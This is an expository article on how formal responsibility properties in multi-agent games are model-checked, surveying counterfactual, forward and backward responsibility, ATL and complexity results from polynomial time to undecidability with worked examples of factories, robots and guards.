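# Model checking and computational complexity of responsibility properties

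## What is being checked, and how is its difficulty measured?

Model checking is a family of algorithmic methods for deciding whether a mathematical model of a system has a given property. Computer scientists developed it for hardware and software, where a typical property is that a program never reaches an error state. More recently, researchers have applied the same methods to statements about responsibility. For example, after two automated vehicles collide, an engineer may want to know whether either of them could have prevented it. Before an algorithm can answer, someone has to write down which choices each vehicle had and what "could have prevented" means. Computational complexity theory measures the difficulty of answering by how much time or memory the algorithm needs as the model grows.

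"Responsible" has a narrower meaning here than in a courtroom. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, call their approach descriptive. They look at what agents did and could have done but leave out intentions and values, so they avoid the term "blameworthiness". Most of the formal literature is also descriptive in this sense.

### Models of interacting agents

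The simplest model is a transition system, which consists of a finite set of states, the allowed moves between them and a starting state. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) writes it as a triple (S, →, s_init). *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (2024) adds a set of bad states that the system cannot leave once it enters them, which suits accidents and crashes. A run is one path through the system from the starting state, written s₀ → s₁ → s₂ and so on.

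A concurrent game structure records which agent makes each choice, which a transition system does not. At each step, all agents choose a move at the same time, and the combination of moves determines the next state. Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby (2008), in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL*, represent this with a transition table Edg, where Edg(s, m₁, …, m_k) is the state that follows s when agents 1 to k choose moves m₁ to m_k. For example, if two cars at a junction can each brake or drive on, the table lists the next state for each of the four combinations of moves.

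A coalition is any set A of agents, including a set of one. A strategy for a coalition is a rule f that maps each history s₀…s_t to a move for every member. The coalition can enforce a property φ if it has a strategy that, when followed, makes φ true on every possible run, whatever the other agents do. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a formal language for such claims, expresses this as ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ.

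Agents often see only part of what is going on. To model this, modellers group the states that an agent cannot tell apart and require its strategy to choose the same move in every state in a group. Many papers also use tree-shaped games, called extensive form games, in which each branch is a choice and each leaf is a final outcome. The agents in these games usually move one after another.

### Counterfactual responsibility and the two factories

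Most definitions start from the principle of alternative possibilities, which says that a person is responsible for an act only if he could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated this principle in 1969 in order to attack it. In the formal version, which is stricter about "could", an agent is counterfactually responsible for an outcome φ on a run if φ occurred and, at some point on that run, the agent had a strategy that guaranteed φ would not occur whatever the other agents did. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) gives this definition for game trees, following earlier work. This definition also turns Frankfurt's "only if" into "if and only if", so an agent who had such a strategy is responsible whenever φ occurs.

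In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) adapt an example from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Two factories, A and B, stand on a river, and 15 kg of pollutant is enough to kill the fish. If A holds 20 kg, B holds 10 kg, and both dump, only A is responsible, because A could have saved the fish by not dumping and B could not. If each holds 10 kg and both dump, either could have saved the fish by not dumping, so both are responsible. Researchers call this second case diffusion of responsibility.

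In this variant, each factory holds 20 kg, so either load is enough to kill. We write 1 for "dump" and 0 for "do not dump", with A's choice first.

| Choices (A, B) | Fish | Responsible if both act at once | Responsible if B acts after seeing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | alive | – | – |
| (1, 0) | dead | nobody | nobody |
| (0, 1) | dead | nobody | B |
| (1, 1) | dead | nobody | nobody |

When the factories act at the same time, neither can guarantee that the fish survive by holding back, since the other may dump. The fish die under three of the four combinations, and no single factory is responsible under any of them. This is a responsibility void, which many papers call a responsibility gap.

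When B moves second and sees that A has held back, B knows that the fate of the fish depends on B alone, and is responsible if B dumps anyway. The void is then limited to the two combinations in which A dumps. In those, A could not have been sure of saving the fish, because B had yet to move, and B could do nothing once A's 20 kg was in the water. Jiang and Naumov compare this with give-way signs and the "priority to the right" rule, which put drivers in an order and so make it possible to hold a particular driver responsible for a crash.

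In the simultaneous case, B is not responsible under this definition even if B dumps and A does not, because B could not have guaranteed the fish's survival whatever A did. Many people would find this odd, since B's dumping killed the fish. Baier and colleagues define a weaker notion, causal responsibility, under which an agent is responsible if changing its own strategy would have prevented the outcome while the other agents' strategies stayed fixed. Under that test B is responsible at (0, 1) and A at (1, 0), and only at (1, 1) is neither factory individually responsible. So whether a void exists depends partly on which definition the algorithm is given.

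### Looking forward and looking back

Everything so far concerned one agent and one course of events. Baier and colleagues extend it in two directions. Forward responsibility concerns the whole model before anything has happened. A coalition is responsible in this sense if it has a strategy that prevents the outcome on every run and no smaller part of it has one. Without this minimality condition, adding an uninvolved passer-by to a responsible coalition would give another responsible coalition.

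Backward responsibility applies to a run on which the outcome occurred. A coalition is backward responsible if, at some point on that run and given what its members knew, it could have guaranteed that the outcome would not occur, and no smaller part of the coalition could have done so. Counterfactual responsibility of a single agent is the case where the coalition has one member.

With 20 kg each and B moving second, the only forward responsible coalition is {A, B}, because the fish survive only if both hold back. On the run where A holds back and B dumps, the backward responsible coalition is {B}. On either run where A dumps, it is {A, B}. The table lists "nobody" for those runs, although the two factories together had a plan that would have kept the fish alive.

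Forward and backward responsibility differ more sharply in another example from Baier and colleagues. Four bystanders reach an accident one after another, three victims need first aid, and each bystander can help one. Any three of the four form a forward responsible coalition. If the first and third help and the others walk on, the only backward responsible coalition is the fourth bystander alone, who arrived knowing that one victim was left and nobody else was coming. The second also walked on, but could not have been certain that helping would make the difference.

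### Five different questions

"Is it hard to check responsibility?" has no single answer, because it runs together several problems with different inputs:

- Is this particular coalition responsible for the outcome?
- Does this agent belong to some responsible coalition?
- How large is this agent's share of the responsibility?
- Is the design free of voids, so that every bad outcome it allows would leave at least one agent responsible?
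- Is a given formula about responsibility satisfiable, meaning true in at least one model?

The last question, satisfiability, is whether any model makes a given formula true, whereas model checking decides whether the formula holds in a particular model. For example, a model checker would evaluate "the fish are dead and no single factory is responsible" for particular factories with particular stocks. The formula is satisfiable because it is true in the 20 kg case. "A is responsible for the death of the fish, and the fish are alive" is unsatisfiable because the definition of responsibility requires that the outcome occurred. Checking satisfiability before a system is built can expose a set of requirements that no system could meet. Satisfiability is usually harder than model checking because there is no given model to limit the search.

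### How complexity theory grades them

Complexity theorists sort problems by how the time or memory needed in the worst case grows with the length of the input. Membership in a class such as NP puts an upper limit on a problem's difficulty. A problem is "hard" for a class if every problem in the class translates efficiently into it, and "complete" if it is also in the class. Software often does much better than these worst cases on the models that engineers write.

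P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in time bounded by a polynomial in the input length, such as n² or n³. If the whole game is written out as a tree, an algorithm can check whether factory B can save the fish by working up from the leaves. It marks each leaf where the fish live. Moving up, it marks a node where B chooses if at least one branch leads to a marked node, and a node where A chooses if all branches do. It visits each node only once. Baier and colleagues prove that checking a named coalition takes polynomial time for all their notions of responsibility, even when agents have only partial information.

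NP contains the problems where a "yes" answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether Bob, one of 30 agents, belongs to some responsible coalition. He is in 2²⁹ possible coalitions, more than 500 million, so trying them all is slow, but checking the right one is quick if somebody names it. Baier and colleagues place this problem in NP but do not claim that it is NP-hard. No one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest problems in NP, and most researchers believe that none exists, though nobody has proved it.

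#P (pronounced "sharp P") is about counting the proofs. Let the 30 agents join a coalition one at a time. In how many of the possible orders is Bob the one whose arrival gives the coalition the power to prevent the harm? Counts of this kind underlie the Shapley value, the usual way of dividing responsibility into shares.

The polynomial hierarchy extends above NP, and its levels correspond to alternating "there is" (∃) and "for all" (∀). A Σ₂ question has the form ∃∀, such as whether a coalition has a joint move that keeps the alarm silent whatever the others do. Naming such a move is no longer enough to prove the answer is yes, because the move must still be tested against every reply, and there may be exponentially many. A Π₂ question has the form ∀∃, such as whether the others can answer every move of the coalition in a way that keeps the alarm silent. A Π₃ question adds another quantifier,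 giving ∀∃∀. The question about voids has this form, since it asks whether, for every harmful combination of actions, some agent had an alternative that would have prevented the harm whatever the others chose later. Jiang and Naumov (2025) show in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* that this question is complete for Π₃ when a formula describes the design.

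These quantifiers come straight out of the definition of responsibility. For the factories with B moving second, let a and b be the actual choices and a′ and b′ the alternatives. Then the two conditions are:

A is responsible: (a ∨ b) ∧ ∃a′ ∀b′ ¬(a′ ∨ b′)

B is responsible: (a ∨ b) ∧ ∃b′ ¬(a ∨ b′)

The first half of each condition requires that somebody dumped, and the second half requires that a safe alternative existed. A's alternative must be safe for every b′, while B's only has to be safe given the actual a. If A and B act simultaneously, B's alternative must also be safe for every a′, so B's condition fails.

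PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, suppose a guard and an intruder take turns setting switches, n turns each, and each switch is set only once. The problem is to decide whether the guard can ensure that the final setting leaves the door locked. The number of alternations between the players grows with n, and the tree of possible games has 2²ⁿ leaves, but an algorithm can explore one branch at a time and reuse the memory. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, obtain a PSPACE bound for a logic that can express degrees of responsibility in games with chance.

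Problems in EXPTIME may need time exponential in the size of the input. One example is a game in which the guard and the intruder flip the n switches back and forth for as long as they like, under rules set by a short program. The problem is to decide whether the guard can keep the door locked forever. The game can pass through all 2ⁿ settings of the switches, and in general the algorithm has to keep track of them. The hardest problems in this class provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

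NEXPTIME is to EXPTIME as NP is to P. A "yes" answer has a proof, but the proof may be exponentially long. For example, suppose two guards are in separate rooms. Each receives a private message of n bits and must reply without contacting the other, and a short program determines which pairs of replies are acceptable for each pair of messages. The problem is to decide whether the guards have a plan that always works. Each guard's plan is a table with 2ⁿ rows, so writing down a plan takes exponential space.

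Finally, a problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers every instance correctly, even with unlimited time and memory. Model checking can be undecidable even for small, finite models. Suppose that the guards each see only part of the building, remember everything they have seen, and must keep the building safe forever. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) proves that model checking ATL for such agents is undecidable. The proof encodes an arbitrary computer program as a game, so a model checker for these games could decide whether any given program runs forever. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can do this.

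### The same system, written two ways

All of these grades depend on the length of the input, which depends on how the model is written. An explicit representation lists everything, so for n agents with two actions each, its table of outcomes has 2ⁿ rows: four for the two factories, about a million for 20 factories and about a trillion for 40. A symbolic representation describes the same outcomes with a formula or a program, such as "the fish die if p₁ or p₂ or … or p₄₀", which fits on one line.

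Shi proves that one can evaluate any formula φ of her responsibility logic on a game tree G in time proportional to |φ|·|G|, the length of the formula times the number of nodes, which is about as good as one could hope for. But if the input is a one-line description of 40 factories, the tree has more than a trillion leaves, and the same algorithm takes time exponential in the length of the description. Jiang and Naumov point out that her result then gives only an exponential upper bound.

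The same thing happened with ATL. The original papers gave an algorithm that runs in time proportional to the number of transitions times the length of the formula, and concluded that the problem was in P. Laroussinie and colleagues show that this holds only for explicit transition tables, which need pᵏ entries for a single state with k agents and p moves each. They also study a compact encoding in which each state has an ordered list of rules, and the first rule that applies determines the next state. The factories need only two rules: if anyone dumps, go to "dead"; otherwise go to "alive". With this encoding, deciding whether a coalition can force a given result in one step is complete for Σ₂. Model checking full ATL is complete for a slightly higher class, Δ₃, which contains the problems that can be solved in polynomial time with an oracle that answers Σ₂ questions in one step.

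Even that encoding lists every state. Most practical modelling languages compress the states too, by describing them with variables, so n switches represent 2ⁿ states. The game of the guard and the intruder with unlimited flips is described this way. If the game were written out state by state, an algorithm could solve it in polynomial time. It reaches EXPTIME only because its description is so short.

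## How is a coalition's responsibility decided when the whole game is written out?

If a model lists every state and every combination of moves, an algorithm can work backwards from an outcome to find out whether a coalition could have prevented it. The algorithm treats the coalition as one player, who chooses a move for every member, and all other agents as one opponent. Then it computes the states from which the coalition can avoid the outcome whatever the opponent does.

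### Working backwards from a crash

Take a warehouse with a dispatcher, D, and two delivery robots, 1 and 2. The outcome to avoid is a crash.

| State | Who chooses | Moves and next states |
|---|---|---|
| depot | D | send by crossing → crossing; send by corridor → corridor |
| crossing | robot 1 | wait → done; enter → standoff |
| standoff | robot 2 | brake → done; drive on → crash |
| corridor | both robots at once | same choice → done; different choices → crash |
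| done | nobody | stays |
| crash | nobody | stays |

The robots meet head-on in the corridor, and each swerves to its own left or right without knowing what the other will do. They pass safely if both choose left or both choose right.

For a given coalition, the algorithm maintains a set W of states:

1. Put every state except "crash" into W.
2. For each state in W, look for a joint move of the coalition after which every possible reply leads to a state in W. If there is no such move, remove the state.
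3. Repeat step 2 until a round removes nothing.

The states that remain are exactly those from which the coalition can avoid the crash forever. It does this by always choosing a move that passes the test in step 2. This strategy depends only on the current state, so the algorithm doesn't need to consider strategies that use the whole history.

For D alone, W starts with five states. The first round removes "corridor", because the robots may choose different sides, and "standoff", because robot 2 may drive on. The second round removes "crossing", because robot 1 may enter. The third removes "depot", because both of D's moves now lead to states outside W. Only "done" remains, so D alone can never guarantee a safe delivery. The same procedure gives these results for the other coalitions:

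| Coalition | States from which it can avoid the crash |
|---|---|
| {D} | done |
| {1} | crossing, done |
| {2} | crossing, standoff, done |
| {D, 1} | depot, crossing, done |
| {D, 2} | depot, crossing, standoff, done |
| {1, 2} | depot, crossing, standoff, corridor, done |

A coalition can prevent the crash in advance if its row contains "depot". No single agent's row contains it, but every pair's row does, so the three pairs are the forward responsible coalitions.

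The table can also be used to determine backward responsibility. Suppose D sends the robots by the crossing, robot 1 enters and robot 2 drives on. The run passes through "crossing", which is in the rows of both robots, so each robot is individually responsible for the crash and D is not. If the crash happens in the corridor instead, no single agent's row contains a state on the run, so there is a responsibility void, although each of the three pairs is backward responsible.

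These answers depend on where the modeller ends the game. Suppose the robots return to the depot after each delivery and start again, and the outcome is now a crash at any time. Robot 2 can no longer guarantee avoiding a crash, because even if it brakes at the crossing, D may send it down the corridor next time. Its row becomes empty, so under the definition it is not individually responsible for a crash that it caused by driving on. To hold robot 2 responsible, the modeller has to limit the outcome to a crash during this delivery.

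### The same computation as ATL model checking

In ATL, the claim that the two robots can avoid the crash is ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G ¬crash, where G means "always". Forward responsibility also requires minimality, so {1, 2} is forward responsible if the following formula is true at the depot:

⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G ¬crash ∧ ¬⟨⟨1⟩⟩G ¬crash ∧ ¬⟨⟨2⟩⟩G ¬crash

*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur et al., 2002) uses the loop above to evaluate formulas of this kind. The algorithm evaluates the innermost parts of a formula first, so when it reaches an operator, it has already computed the states where that operator's parts are true.

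A naive version of the loop may need as many rounds as there are states and read the whole transition table in each. To avoid this, Alur and colleagues turn the game into one where the two sides alternate. Each joint move of the coalition becomes a new node, from which the opponent picks one of the possible results. Robot 2 in the corridor gets two new nodes, "left" and "right", each with arrows to "done" and "crash". The new graph grows only in proportion to m, the number of transitions in the original game (12 in the warehouse, four of them in the corridor). Known algorithms solve such alternating games in linear time, which gives the running time mentioned earlier, O(m·ℓ) for a formula of length ℓ.

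Letting the opponent see the coalition's move first does not change whether the coalition can win, because a winning strategy has to work against every reply anyway. If the coalition has no winning strategy, its opponents may not have one either. In the corridor, for example, robot 1 cannot guarantee a safe pass and robot 2 cannot guarantee a crash. But if agents take turns and see everything, one side always has a winning strategy.

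Alur and colleagues also prove that the problem is P-complete, even when the formula is fixed and the agents take turns. Most researchers doubt that parallel processors could speed up such problems much. The difficulty comes from chaining many steps together, since Laroussinie and colleagues show that a constant-depth circuit can carry out step 2 for a single state, however large the transition table is.

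### Three notions on a game tree

So far every agent could see the current state. Baier and colleagues drop this assumption. They write the game as a tree whose leaves are labelled E if the outcome occurred and ¬E if it did not. Some nodes belong to Nature, a player who moves at random with fixed probabilities. An information set is a group of nodes that an agent cannot tell apart. Information sets can also represent simultaneous moves. In the corridor example, robot 1 chooses first in the tree, but robot 2's two nodes are in one information set, so robot 2 chooses without knowing what robot 1 did. Baier and colleagues assume perfect recall, meaning that agents never forget what they have observed or done.

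Merging a coalition into one player pools its members' knowledge, so if any member can tell two nodes apart, the merged player can too. Two nodes stay in the same information set only if they were in the same set before the merge and the coalition has the same history of information sets and moves at both.

Forward responsibility carries over directly to the merged player. For a run that ended in E, Baier and colleagues distinguish two notions.

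They call the backward responsibility described so far "strategic". On a tree, the preventing strategy must work from every node in the information set that the run had reached, including those where the game was not, so a plan that would have worked only by luck does not count.

The other notion, causal backward responsibility, extends the causal test from the factory example to coalitions. It takes as input the run and a complete strategy for every agent, and it holds fixed the other agents' strategies and Nature's random choices on the run. Again, no smaller coalition may pass the test. In a model without hidden information, the test matches the legal "but-for" test.

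Baier and colleagues illustrate the difference between forward, strategic and causal responsibility with a firing squad of ten marksmen. One rifle holds a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksmen can be sure that the prisoner survives only if all ten hold their fire, so the whole squad is the only coalition responsible in the forward or strategic sense. In the causal sense, the marksman with the live bullet is responsible alone.

 

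Each notion of responsibility applies first to coalitions. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains that the Shapley value then determines each individual's share.

Deciding causal responsibility requires information that a run does not contain. Suppose the robots crash in the corridor. Each robot is causally responsible, because swerving the other way would have avoided the crash. Whether D is responsible too depends on what the robots would have done at the crossing. D could have avoided the crash by choosing the other route if robot 1 would have waited at the crossing, but not if robot 1 would have entered it and robot 2 would have driven on. Shi objects to a related definition based on agents' strategies, because it may be impossible to observe what an agent would have done in a situation that never arose. She makes an exception for pre-programmed agents, whose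 strategies people can observe.

### How the forward and backward notions fit together

Baier and colleagues prove that, under perfect recall, a coalition is forward responsible if and only if it is a minimal coalition that contains a strategically responsible coalition for each run ending in E. In the warehouse, robot 1 alone is responsible for the crash at the crossing but not for the one in the corridor, so it is not forward responsible. The pair {D, 1} contains a responsible coalition for each crash. The theorem connects responsibility for a type of event with responsibility for a particular event, a link they say earlier work had left open.

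One direction of the proof is immediate, because a coalition that can avoid E from the start can avoid it at the first node of every run. For the other direction, each run that ends in E has a first information set from which the coalition could have guaranteed ¬E. Perfect recall ensures that any two of these information sets are either identical or never on the same path. The coalition's local plans therefore cannot conflict, and together they form one strategy for the whole game. For example, robots 1 and 2 have a plan for the crossing (robot 2 brakes) and a plan for the corridor (both swerve left). Together, these plans prevent the crash whichever route D picks.

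The proof depends on pooling. Baier and colleagues introduce it with matching pennies, a game in which two players independently choose heads or tails and E is the event that their choices differ. The corridor has the same structure. In the tree, player 2 cannot tell which side player 1 chose. If the merged player inherited this information set unchanged, it would not know which choice it had just made.

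The theorem fails without pooling. The paper's counterexample is a different game with three players, and the following story has the same structure. A saboteur disables either the north or the south pump. An inspector sees which one, and a technician, who does not, has to repair one pump before the site floods. Without pooling, the inspector and the technician are backward responsible for every flood, because for each pump there is a plan that would have worked from the moment the inspector saw the damage. But the plans differ, and the technician cannot tell which to follow, so the pair has no strategy that works from the start and is not forward responsible. With pooling, the pair knows which pump is broken, and the theorem holds.

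Pooled knowledge is a strong assumption for robots without a radio link or people who had no chance to talk, because it means attributing to a coalition a power that its members might have had only if they had shared what they knew.

*Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) had earlier defined forward and backward responsibility for concurrent game structures. Baier and colleagues object that its backward notion requires the alternative strategy to work only from the actual state, not from every state the agent could not tell apart from it. In matching pennies, this notion makes player 2 responsible but not player 1, although both chose at the same time with the same knowledge.

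### Polynomial time through zero-sum games

Once there are information sets, marking nodes from the leaves upwards gives wrong answers. In the corridor, robot 2 has a safe reply at each of its two nodes, left if robot 1 went left and right if robot 1 went right. The marking procedure would therefore label the crash as preventable by robot 2 alone. But robot 2 cannot prevent it alone, because it has to make the same choice at both nodes.

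Baier and colleagues instead turn each notion into a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other side's loss. The coalition gets a payoff of 1 if E does not occur. Its equilibrium payoff is the probability that it avoids E when both sides play optimally. The coalition can guarantee ¬E exactly when this payoff is 1. Game theorists showed in the 1990s how to compute the payoff in time polynomial in the size of the tree if both players have perfect recall. Pooling gives the merged players perfect recall, so the method applies.

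The three notions need slightly different games:

- For forward responsibility, the algorithm solves the merged game from the root.
- For strategic backward responsibility, it solves one game for each node s on the run. An extra opponent begins by picking any node in the information set of s, which forces the coalition to find a plan that works from all of them.
- For causal backward responsibility, it deletes the branches that the other agents' strategies never take, along with the random moves that Nature did not make on the run, and solves what remains.

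The algorithm must then test whether the coalition is minimal. A coalition of 20 agents has more than a million subsets, but 21 tests are enough. One test covers the whole coalition, and the other 20 cover the coalitions formed by leaving out one member. If a smaller subset could avoid the outcome, so could every coalition that contains it, because the extra members can only add options and information. At least one of those 20 tests would therefore succeed. In general, a coalition C needs |C| + 1 tests, each taking polynomial time.

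### When nobody names the coalition

Finding some forward responsible coalition is also easy, provided that all agents together can prevent the outcome. An algorithm can start with all the agents and go through them one by one, dropping each one if the remaining agents can still prevent the outcome. The result can depend on the order, as in the warehouse, where dropping D first leaves {1, 2} and dropping robot 1 first leaves {D, 2}.

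This shortcut does not determine whether a particular agent belongs to a responsible coalition, which is the problem that Baier and colleagues place in NP. The procedure that ended with {1, 2} does not show that D belongs to two other responsible coalitions. To find them, an algorithm has to search for a group that fails without D and succeeds with D. The |C| + 1 tests then confirm a correct guess quickly.

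The shape of the game determines how much the number of possible coalitions matters. Suppose 30 people pass a burning bin one after another, and each can put the fire out, which ends the game, or walk on. The tree has only 61 nodes, but there are over a billion coalitions. If all 30 agents instead choose between two moves at the same time, the transition table already has over a billion entries. Laroussinie and colleagues rely on this in their circuit for step 2, which contains a separate part for every possible coalition and is still polynomial in the size of the table. An algorithm could also try every coalition in such a model in time polynomial in the size of the input, because the input is so large.

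### Formulas that mention responsibility

The methods above test a coalition against a fixed outcome. In Shi's logic, the outcome can also be a statement about responsibility. The formula C_a φ means that agent a is counterfactually responsible for φ. The formula S_a φ means that a is responsible for seeing to it that φ: a was able to guarantee φ at every point of the run, and a's choice removed the last chance to avoid φ. Shi proves that neither operator can replace the other.

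Her example is executive clemency in Montana. A board either denies a prisoner's petition (leaf w₁) or recommends it to the governor, who then refuses it (w₂) or grants it (w₃). The prisoner stays in prison at w₁ and w₂.

To evaluate "the governor is counterfactually responsible for the imprisonment", the algorithm first works upwards from the leaves to find the nodes from which the governor can reach w₃. These are w₃ itself and the governor's own node. It then collects the leaves below those nodes, w₂ and w₃, and keeps those where the prisoner is in prison. The formula is true only at w₂.

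The set {w₂} can now serve as the outcome for another operator. The board can avoid w₂ by denying the petition, so at w₂ the board is counterfactually responsible for the fact that the governor is counterfactually responsible for the imprisonment.

Each operator takes a fixed number of passes over the tree, which explains the O(|φ|·|G|) bound given earlier, where |G| is the number of tree nodes. The result covers single agents who see every earlier move. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) reports an efficient model-checking procedure for a logic of group responsibility that includes probability, time and knowledge.

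Counting tree nodes is less favourable than counting transitions in a graph, because a tree repeats a state for every path that leads to it. The tree for one warehouse delivery has 13 nodes, including seven leaves, four of them without a crash. The tree for ten consecutive deliveries has 4¹⁰ leaves without a crash, more than a million, while a graph that tracks the delivery number needs only about 50 states.

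## When does the check become intractable or undecidable?

The backward algorithm runs in polynomial time because the model lists every state and every combination of moves, and because the coalition knows the current state or at least pools what its members know. Realistic models often lack one of these features, which makes the check harder. They may have dozens of agents, use a short program in place of the list of states, or let each agent see only part of what happens. If several agents with different partial views also remember everything they have seen, no algorithm can answer every case.

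### Many agents

Step 2 of the backward loop looks for a joint move of the coalition that is safe against every possible reply. If the model contains a full transition table, the algorithm only has to read it, but if the model uses a few rules instead, the algorithm has to search the combinations itself.

Laroussinie and colleagues use a construction by Jamroga and Dix to show how hard this search is. Each variable of a Boolean formula φ, with variables x₁…xₙ and y₁…yₙ, is controlled by an agent who sets it to true or false. All agents choose at once. Two rules then determine the next state. If φ is true, the system goes to "safe"; otherwise it goes to "crash". The x-agents can prevent the crash exactly when some setting of the x's makes φ true for every setting of the y's. Deciding whether such a setting exists is the standard Σ₂-complete problem.

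Responsibility also requires minimality, the negative claim that if any one member left the coalition, the rest could not have prevented the crash. Jamroga and Dix had concluded that model checking all of ATL was Σ₂-complete, but Laroussinie and colleagues found a flaw in how their algorithm handles negation. When a coalition cannot enforce something, its opponents cannot necessarily enforce the opposite, as the two robots in the corridor showed. The Σ₂ result holds only for formulas without negation, so it does not cover minimality. The right class for full ATL is Δ₃. The formulas that make the problem this hard are nested, so one Σ₂ question depends on the answer to another. Checking whether a coalition C is forward responsible for a crash is simpler because it requires answering only |C| + 1 separate Σ₂ questions.

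A different encoding lowers the complexity. In an alternating transition system, each agent's move is a set of states, and the next state is the only state in all the chosen sets. Once the coalition has moved, the possible next states are those that lie in every member's set and in at least one available set of every other agent. An algorithm can find these states quickly, without trying the other agents' replies one by one. It still has to search for the coalition's move, and Laroussinie and colleagues show that this one-step problem is NP-complete. Model checking full ATL on these systems is complete for Δ₂, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with an oracle that answers NP questions in one step.

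If the number of agents is fixed, the difficulty disappears. For example, with three agents and p moves each, a full table has at most p³ rows per state. The table also shrinks if many agents are interchangeable. In *Concurrent Game Structures with Roles*, Pedersen, Dyrkolbotn and colleagues (2013) group such agents into roles and record only how many agents in each role choose each action. For 40 identical factories, the table then has 41 rows instead of about a trillion. The model's size is still exponential in the number of roles, but for a fixed number of roles and actions it is polynomial in the number of agents.

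One example is a network of sensors that raises an alarm when at least k of them report something. With ten sensors and k = 3, a coalition can prevent the alarm only if at most two sensors are outside it. Every set of eight sensors is therefore forward responsible for the alarm. There are 45 such sets, but because the sensors are interchangeable, an algorithm needs to check only one coalition of each size.

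### Models written as programs

The encodings above shorten the list of moves but still list every state. *On the Complexity of Practical ATL Model Checking*, by van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge, studies models written in a simplified version of the Reactive Modules Language, which the ATL model checker MOCHA uses. In this language, each agent is a module that controls some Boolean variables. Its possible moves are guarded commands, each with a condition and an update. For example, a robot might have the command "if the crossing is clear, set *moving* to true". If the conditions of several commands hold, the module chooses one of those commands.

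The program for twenty robots with three Boolean variables each may fit on a few pages, but the robots can have up to 2⁶⁰ joint states, more than a billion billion.

Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that model checking ATL is EXPTIME-complete for these programs. As in the game of the guard and the intruder, an algorithm can expand the program into its full list of states and run the backward loop on that list, and any method needs exponential time in the worst case.

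The check is so hard because it must determine what a coalition could have prevented. For CTL, an older logic about what can or must happen, model checking concurrent programs is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can find out whether a crash is possible by following one run at a time, storing little more than the current state. To find out whether the robots could have prevented the crash, it must account for every possible reply at every step, and a run can pass through exponentially many states.

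The check is easier when the formula looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. Coalition Logic is the part of ATL whose only temporal operator is "in the next state", and van der Hoek and colleagues show that model checking it on these programs is PSPACE-complete. To express that the robots can avoid a crash for the next ten steps, the formula nests this operator ten times. The length of the formula limits how deep an algorithm has to search, so polynomial memory is enough.

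Both results match the complexity of satisfiability for the same logics, so model checking loses its usual advantage when the model is a short program.

### Hidden information

As the corridor example showed, working backwards ignores the condition that an agent must make the same choice in states it cannot tell apart. Researchers call a strategy that meets this condition "uniform".

The following game shows how hard it can be to find a uniform strategy. An inspector picks a clause from a list, such as "x or y". A robot sees the clause and picks one of its entries, say "x". It then reaches a switch for that variable, sets it to true or false, and crashes unless the setting matches the entry. All the switches for a given variable look the same, so a robot without memory must set that variable the same way every time.

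Suppose the list contains "x or y", "not x or y" and "x or not y". The robot is safe if it sets both variables to true and always picks an entry made true by that setting. If the inspector adds "not x or not y", no setting satisfies all four clauses, so the robot has no safe strategy. The backward loop would still report one, because it could set x to true after one clause and false after another.

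The robot has a safe strategy exactly when the list of clauses is satisfiable. The problem is therefore at least as hard as Boolean satisfiability, which is NP-complete. It is also in NP, because a memoryless strategy is a table with one move per state for each member. Given this table, an algorithm can delete the moves the strategy never makes and check whether a crash is still reachable.

Model checking full ATL is Δ₂-complete when agents have imperfect information and use memoryless strategies, even if the model lists all its states and transitions. Malvone (2023) collects this and related results in *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems*.

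### Memory

As the backward loop showed, memory makes no difference to ATL if agents see everything, but it can change who is responsible when information is hidden. In the inspector's game, a robot that remembers which entry it picked can always set the switch to match, even if the list of clauses is unsatisfiable, so it is forward responsible for a crash. A robot without memory is not forward responsible when it faces the four clauses, because it has no strategy that is safe from the start for every clause the inspector might pick.

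For a single agent with perfect recall, the problem remains decidable because an algorithm can track the set of states the agent considers possible. With n states there are up to 2ⁿ such sets, so a small model turns into a very large game. *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (Berthon, Maubert and colleagues, 2020) reports that John Reif showed that deciding whether a player with imperfect information can force a game into a goal state is EXPTIME-complete, whereas it takes polynomial time if the player sees everything.

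One such set is no longer enough when two agents see different things, because what agent 1 should do depends on what agent 2 will do, which depends on what agent 2 has seen. The proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* uses this dependence to simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer whose head moves along an unlimited tape of cells.

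The game has three agents. Agents 1 and 2 try to avoid an error state forever, and agent 3 opposes them:

1. Agent 3 walks along the tape and stops at a cell or at the gap between two cells. The rest of the run follows only that place and records what happens there as the machine computes.
2. Agent 1 sees only when agent 3 passes a cell, and agent 2 only when it passes a gap. As a result, agent 1 cannot tell cell 4 from the gap to its right, and agent 2 cannot tell that gap from cell 5.
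3. Suppose the machine's head is on cell 4 and has to move right. In the run that follows cell 4, agent 1 must announce this move or cause an error. It must then announce the same move in the run that follows the gap, because the two runs look the same to it.
4. The announcement changes the state of the gap. At the next step, agent 2 must announce the move there, and therefore also in the run that follows cell 5. Cell 5 then records that the head has arrived.

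Agents 1 and 2 swap roles when the head moves left. If the machine halts, no announcement is correct in the run that follows the head's cell, so an error occurs. The two agents can therefore avoid errors forever exactly when the machine never halts, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a machine halts. Perfect recall matters because the agents have to count steps and cells without limit. Their strategies are otherwise simple, since each agent only needs to simulate the machine.

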